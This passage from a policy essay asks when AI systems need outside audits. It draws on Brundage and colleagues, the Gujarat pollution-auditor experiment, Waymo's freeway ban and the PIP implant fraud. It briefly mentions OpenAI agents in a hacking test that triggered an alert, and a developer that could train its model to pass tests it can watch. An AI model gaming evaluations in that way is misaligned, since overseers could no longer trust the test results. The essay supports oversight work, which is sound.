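Giving auditors access is a more serious difficulty, because everyone who can reach a model's weights could leak them. Thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies. An auditor who works for several competitors might also carry secrets from one to another. Companies can reduce these risks by having auditors work on site on monitored computers, or by letting only some members of the team see the most sensitive material. Software that lets outsiders test a model without copying it would also help, but when Brundage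 and colleagues wrote, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried one such tool only on small systems not in commercial use.

The objection that a weak audit gives false comfort can be put in numbers. Suppose that one company in five has a serious hidden weakness and that auditors never report one that isn't there. After a clean report, the chance that the company has such a weakness is

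share of companies with a missed weakness / share of companies with a clean report

If a system has a 20% chance of having a weakness, and an audit that detects 30% of weaknesses finds none, the chance falls to (0.2 × 0.7)/(0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8), or about 15%. If the audit detects 80%, the chance falls to about 5%. The weaker audit is still useful, but it does harm if a customer takes it as proof of safety or the company relaxes its own checks because it passed. Publishing the assurance level with the result, along with a list of what the auditors could not have detected, would make these mistakes less likely.

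Auditors' dependence on their clients will be harder to remedy. Brundage and colleagues see the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. AI auditors can hardly avoid this, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. The paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before taking a job at a company they have audited, and that a public body inspect the auditors themselves. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. That rule would be worth introducing sooner, since experiments in other fields suggest that who pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports.

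### When the government does the testing

Government testers don't need AI companies' fees, but they can come under political pressure. Brundage and colleagues want governments to accredit and supervise private auditors rather than do most of the auditing themselves, partly because public agencies struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. They also want to avoid giving any one institution too much power over AI.

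The US government's testing centre, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), illustrates both problems. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre hired and fired a director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. It has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

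Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a similar account in October, saying that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science and cyber advisers. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more of the attention and money it needs.

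Outsiders would have trouble noticing if what the critics fear happened. The administration's framework for reviewing frontier models is also confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to publish it. If the centre had to release every test result, with only security-sensitive details removed, officials would find it much harder to hide unwelcome results, whichever office the centre's staff reported to.

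## When an outside assessment is warranted

Good outside assessors are scarce, and even a limited audit of a frontier developer costs several hundred thousand dollars. Most AI systems will never get an outside assessment and don't need one. Whether a system needs one depends on how bad the harm could be, who would notice it, whether the provider gains by not looking for it, whether the provider's own staff have the skill to look, and how fast the system changes.

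### Five tests

The severity of the possible harm matters most, because it limits how much any check can be worth. Severity depends partly on whether the harm can be undone. If a company can undo a mistake, it can release the system, monitor it and fix it. It can't undo the theft of model weights, so their security has to be checked beforehand.

People who can see that they have been harmed can reveal a system's faults without a formal assessment. In August 2025, Claude's users noticed worse answers that Anthropic's tests did not detect. A rejected job applicant is much less able to detect bias in a hiring tool. Suppose a fair tool would select 25% of women and 25% of men, while a biased one selects 20% of women and 30% of men. A woman's rejection is only 1.07 times as likely under the biased tool (80% against 75%), so she can infer almost nothing from it about whether the tool is biased.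 Anyone with the records of 1,000 women and 1,000 men would see that the biased tool selected 200 women and 300 men, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

The person with the records needed to find a fault may prefer not to look for it. A bank whose software misses fraud loses its own money, so it has good reason to find the fault. But when a fault hurts someone else, finding it can delay a launch or help a rejected applicant sue, so even competent staff may never run the test.

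Sometimes a company's staff are willing to look for problems but don't know how, particularly in the specialised fields for which the Frontier Model Forum suggests outside help. The company then has a reason to hire outside experts, but they need to be independent only if the company also has a motive to avoid bad news.

Each update to an AI system can introduce a fault, which strengthens the case for an outside assessment, but it can also make the last assessment out of date. If a fault appears at a random point in the year, a yearly audit will find it six months later on average, while a weekly check could find it within days. A fast-changing system therefore needs good monitoring above all, and an outside assessor may be most useful for testing that monitoring.

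### Three systems compared

The tests give different answers for an assistant that drafts a company's internal memos, software that screens job applicants, and a frontier model:

| | Drafting assistant | Hiring screen | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst likely harm | A bad memo, easily corrected | Many people unfairly denied work | Catastrophic misuse or loss of control |
| Who would notice | The employee reading the draft | Hardly anyone without group figures | Users for some faults, perhaps nobody outside for others |
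| Gain from not looking | Small | Large, because bad results invite lawsuits | Large, because bad results can delay a launch |
| Insiders' skill | Usually enough | Often weak at the employer | High, with gaps in special fields |
| Speed of change | Moderate | Moderate, and applicants change too | Very fast |
| Sensible check | Internal tests and sampling | Regular outside assessment | Outside audit of the whole company, plus monitoring |

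Whether the drafting assistant needs an outside assessment depends on how the company uses it. If the company lets it send emails to customers or write letters to patients, a draft may do harm before anyone reviews it, and the company should go through the tests again.

An outside assessment is easiest to justify, relative to its cost, for the hiring screen, because much of the work is arithmetic on records the employer already has. The vendor could pay for one thorough assessment of the software, and each employer would then need only a smaller check of its own passing score and applicants. Current law falls short of this. Few New York City employers have posted the audits the city requires, and the EU will let providers of hiring tools assess their own products.

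Frontier developers are skilled, so the case for auditing them rests on severity, hidden harm and incentives. OpenAI's staff correctly traced the June alert to agents in a hacking test and still let the run continue. An outsider with no stake in the test's results might have judged the risk differently. Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels are useful for deciding separately how deep the audit should go.

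### Driverless cars, where the harm is visible

A car crash is hard to hide, because it leaves damage and often witnesses. Regulators can therefore judge driverless cars largely by what happens on the road, without first inspecting the software.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled its software in June 2026 after 13 reported incidents involving construction zones (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). After the recall, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101. A driver filmed another trying to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways.

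Waymo said that these incidents involved no injuries or collisions. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that, to return to the freeways, the company has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The regulator could require this because of the incidents alone, without first finding the fault in the software.

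Waymo also publishes its own crash analysis. According to Fortune, the company found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. That result is compatible with the ban, because a fleet can have an excellent average and still handle one situation badly, and a near miss with a road crew doesn't count as an injury crash. Outsiders should check how Waymo chose the "comparable" drivers, but California could act without settling that question.

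The ban worked because the incidents were visible, early ones were mild, and the regulator could take cars off the road. It had used such powers before. Cruise, another robotaxi company, lost both its permit to deploy cars and its permit to test them without a human operator, according to a background paper from the California State Assembly. New state rules require companies to report more, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

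When harm is hidden, someone has to reveal it before a regulator can act. For hiring software, a law could require employers to report selection rates by group, which would probably cost less than a full audit of every tool. Random outside checks could then keep the reports accurate. Reporting outcomes is not enough for a frontier model, because the first serious incident may be the catastrophe an audit is meant to prevent.

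### Who pays the auditor: the Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant chose and paid. As safeguards, the regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report. But some audits sold for as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors probably never took them.

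Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants and changed the rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly. Other plants reported paying an average of 24,000.
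- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers also rechecked some plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported only 7% of readings for airborne particles as above the legal limit, while the rechecks put 59% above it. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

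| Particle readings just under the limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecks | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that to about 5%. Firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution under the new ones. The old rules therefore caused much of the false reporting, and replacing a few dishonest firms would not have fixed it.

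The new rules also cut average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, measured about six months after the last audits. J-PAL, the research network to which the researchers belong, puts the fall at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme polluters, so they had the most to fear from an honest report. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state.

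### Would it work for AI?

AI companies also usually choose and pay their assessors, which creates the same temptation. But the experiment tested all the changes together, so a government that copied only one might not get the same result. A higher fee without rechecks, for example, might just give a dishonest auditor more profit. The bonus probably helped on its own, because reported pollution jumped when it began, but the researchers did not randomize it separately.

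The Gujarat system would be easiest to apply to hiring software. If the law fixes the formula, a second auditor with the same records should get the same impact ratios, much as a second engineer should get a similar pollution reading. It would be harder to apply to frontier models, because two competent red teams may find different weaknesses, and a bonus for agreeing with the recheck would encourage both to run the obvious tests. A second team could still check whether the auditor ran the tests it reported and whether the results can be reproduced, provided the company keeps a copy of the audited version.

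Another obstacle is the small number of auditors. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked on the plants. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised organisations and government institutes assessing frontier AI have only a few hundred full-time staff in total. Each organisation also needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where this takes a lot of time, so a public body might assign a frontier auditor for three years instead of one.

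A regulator must also be willing to act on honest reports. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants at least once. California has been similarly firm with Waymo, but New York City mostly waited for complaints about hiring software.

### The implants that the certifier never tested

Hielard and Taix (2018) report that a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), made breast implants with industrial silicone gel, which was cheaper and more dangerous than medical gel. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants, which left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). The company had a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body.

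TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* states that the certifier never tested the implants. TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality management system, as EU law required for this type of device, and PIP deceived it. A French court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison for fraud, including fraud against TÜV Rheinland.

Public inspectors had also missed a chance to catch PIP. France's medical products regulator, ANSM (2020), reports that a June 2001 inspection found a significant number of deviations. Officials accepted PIP's answers, samples passed their tests, and the authorities scheduled no further inspections for a few years. They left the regular checks to the notified body, which PIP had chosen.

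The fraud that caused the scandal could continue because the certifier examined procedures and not the product. Testing implants taken from stock without warning, or comparing the gel PIP bought with the implants it made, would have been much more likely to expose the fraud. The samples that passed in 2001 suggest that one round of testing was not enough.

Courts have disagreed about what the certifier owed patients. The EU Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine devices (Mezher, 2017, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*). France's highest civil court held that they must do both, and check the raw material records, once evidence suggests a device may not comply, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). But a certifier who reads only the paperwork may never come across such evidence. A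 Versailles appeal court cleared the certifier in January 2021, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal*. Four months later, a Paris appeal court found it partly liable, according to MedBound Times' *The PIP Breast Implant Scandal*.

An AI assessor who reads a company's safety policies but never tests its models could make the same mistake. The EU AI Act lets notified bodies demand more tests or run their own, which is an improvement if they do.

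### What a useful assessment needs

An assessor needs access to the system people use, to the records behind it, and sometimes to a version without safeguards, to see how bad a failure could be. Brundage and colleagues want the testing environment to keep the company from watching the tests, because it could then train its model to pass them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they say the auditor should count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

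The assessor must also be free to choose the tests and to follow up on surprises. METR's team could investigate OpenAI's agents but was not asked to judge the safeguards that had failed to stop them. A fixed set of core tests would let readers compare companies, but assessors must be able to add their own.

Payment should come from a source the client doesn't control. Financial auditors often treat more than 10% or 15% of income from one client as a threat to independence, a limit that frontier AI auditors would struggle to meet. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, pools run by regulators and industry levies as alternatives, without choosing one. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the first contributors. Assessors would then not depend on any one developer, but an association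 of developers should not also decide who gets the money. In Gujarat, the plants had no say over the pool or the choice of auditor. A regulator could run a similar pool for AI, funded by a levy.

Publishing an assessment lets others find its mistakes, as researchers did with New York's bias audits. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible and make it feasible for others to repeat their work. At a minimum, readers need to know which version was tested, the scope, the methods, the results and any access the company refused. Assessors can keep some test questions secret so that developers can't train on them.

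Somebody then has to act on the findings and check the repairs. A later experiment in Gujarat shows why information alone is not enough. J-PAL describes 344 factories in Surat that were installing devices to send live pollution readings to the regulator. Half of them, chosen at random, also joined a market for pollution permits, and they cut emissions by 20% to 30% compared with the rest. Both groups had monitors, so the difference came from the market.

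Finally, each assessment needs a trigger for the next one. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, and again after a major release or serious incident. Fast-changing behaviour would be monitored continuously. Each conclusion would come with a list of the conditions it depends on and would lapse when they change. For a hiring screen, the triggers could be a new model version, a new passing score or an unexplained shift in selection rates.

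### Cost and false assurance

A rough formula shows when an assessment is worth its price:

value = chance of a serious fault that insiders missed × chance the assessor finds it × chance someone fixes it × harm avoided

Suppose there is a 20% chance of such a fault, the assessor finds half of them, and the company fixes 80% of what the assessor finds. The assessment then prevents, on average, 8% of the harm a fault would cause, though it would prevent none if the company fixed nothing. At 8%, a $50,000 assessment is worth buying if a fault would do more than $625,000 of harm, and a $1 million assessment is worth buying if it would do more than $12.5 million. The harm from a fault could plausibly exceed the first threshold for a widely used hiring screen and the second for a frontier model, but it would rarely exceed either for a drafting assistant.

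The formula includes harm to everyone. A provider that considers only its own losses will buy too few assessments, which is the main economic reason to require them by law when the harm falls on other people.

A clean report can also do damage if it makes the company relax. Suppose the company's own monitoring catches 60% of serious faults and an assessor catches 30% of the rest, for a total of 72%. If staff then become complacent and their monitoring catches only 40%, the total drops to 58%, which is less than the original monitoring caught alone. The company should therefore not treat a clean report as a reason to cut its monitoring budget.

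Companies can save money by narrowing an outside assessment, as long as the report makes clear what the assessment left out. The Frontier Model Forum notes that assessors often reproduce only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. Assessors can also review the test methods while the developer can still change them, though this won't catch mistakes in running the tests.

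### When to spend the money on monitoring

Internal monitoring is a better use of money than an outside assessment when users can see the faults, the company bears most of the cost of them, and mistakes are easy to reverse. The drafting assistant meets all three conditions. Its owner would gain more from logging versions, rerunning a fixed set of tests after each update and reading a sample of drafts than from an annual certificate.

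Monitoring should also come first when a company has no useful records, because an assessor would have little to examine. If a system changes every week, a company might reasonably spend most of its budget on monitoring and pay an outsider to test the system for a few days a year.

An outside assessor could plant known faults in a copy of the system and see whether the staff notice. If the staff catch all 20 independent faults, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, but the company would learn much more than from a review of its monitoring policy. Where the harm is severe and the company benefits from not looking for faults, the assessor should choose which faults to plant and report the result to someone outside the team that runs the monitoring.
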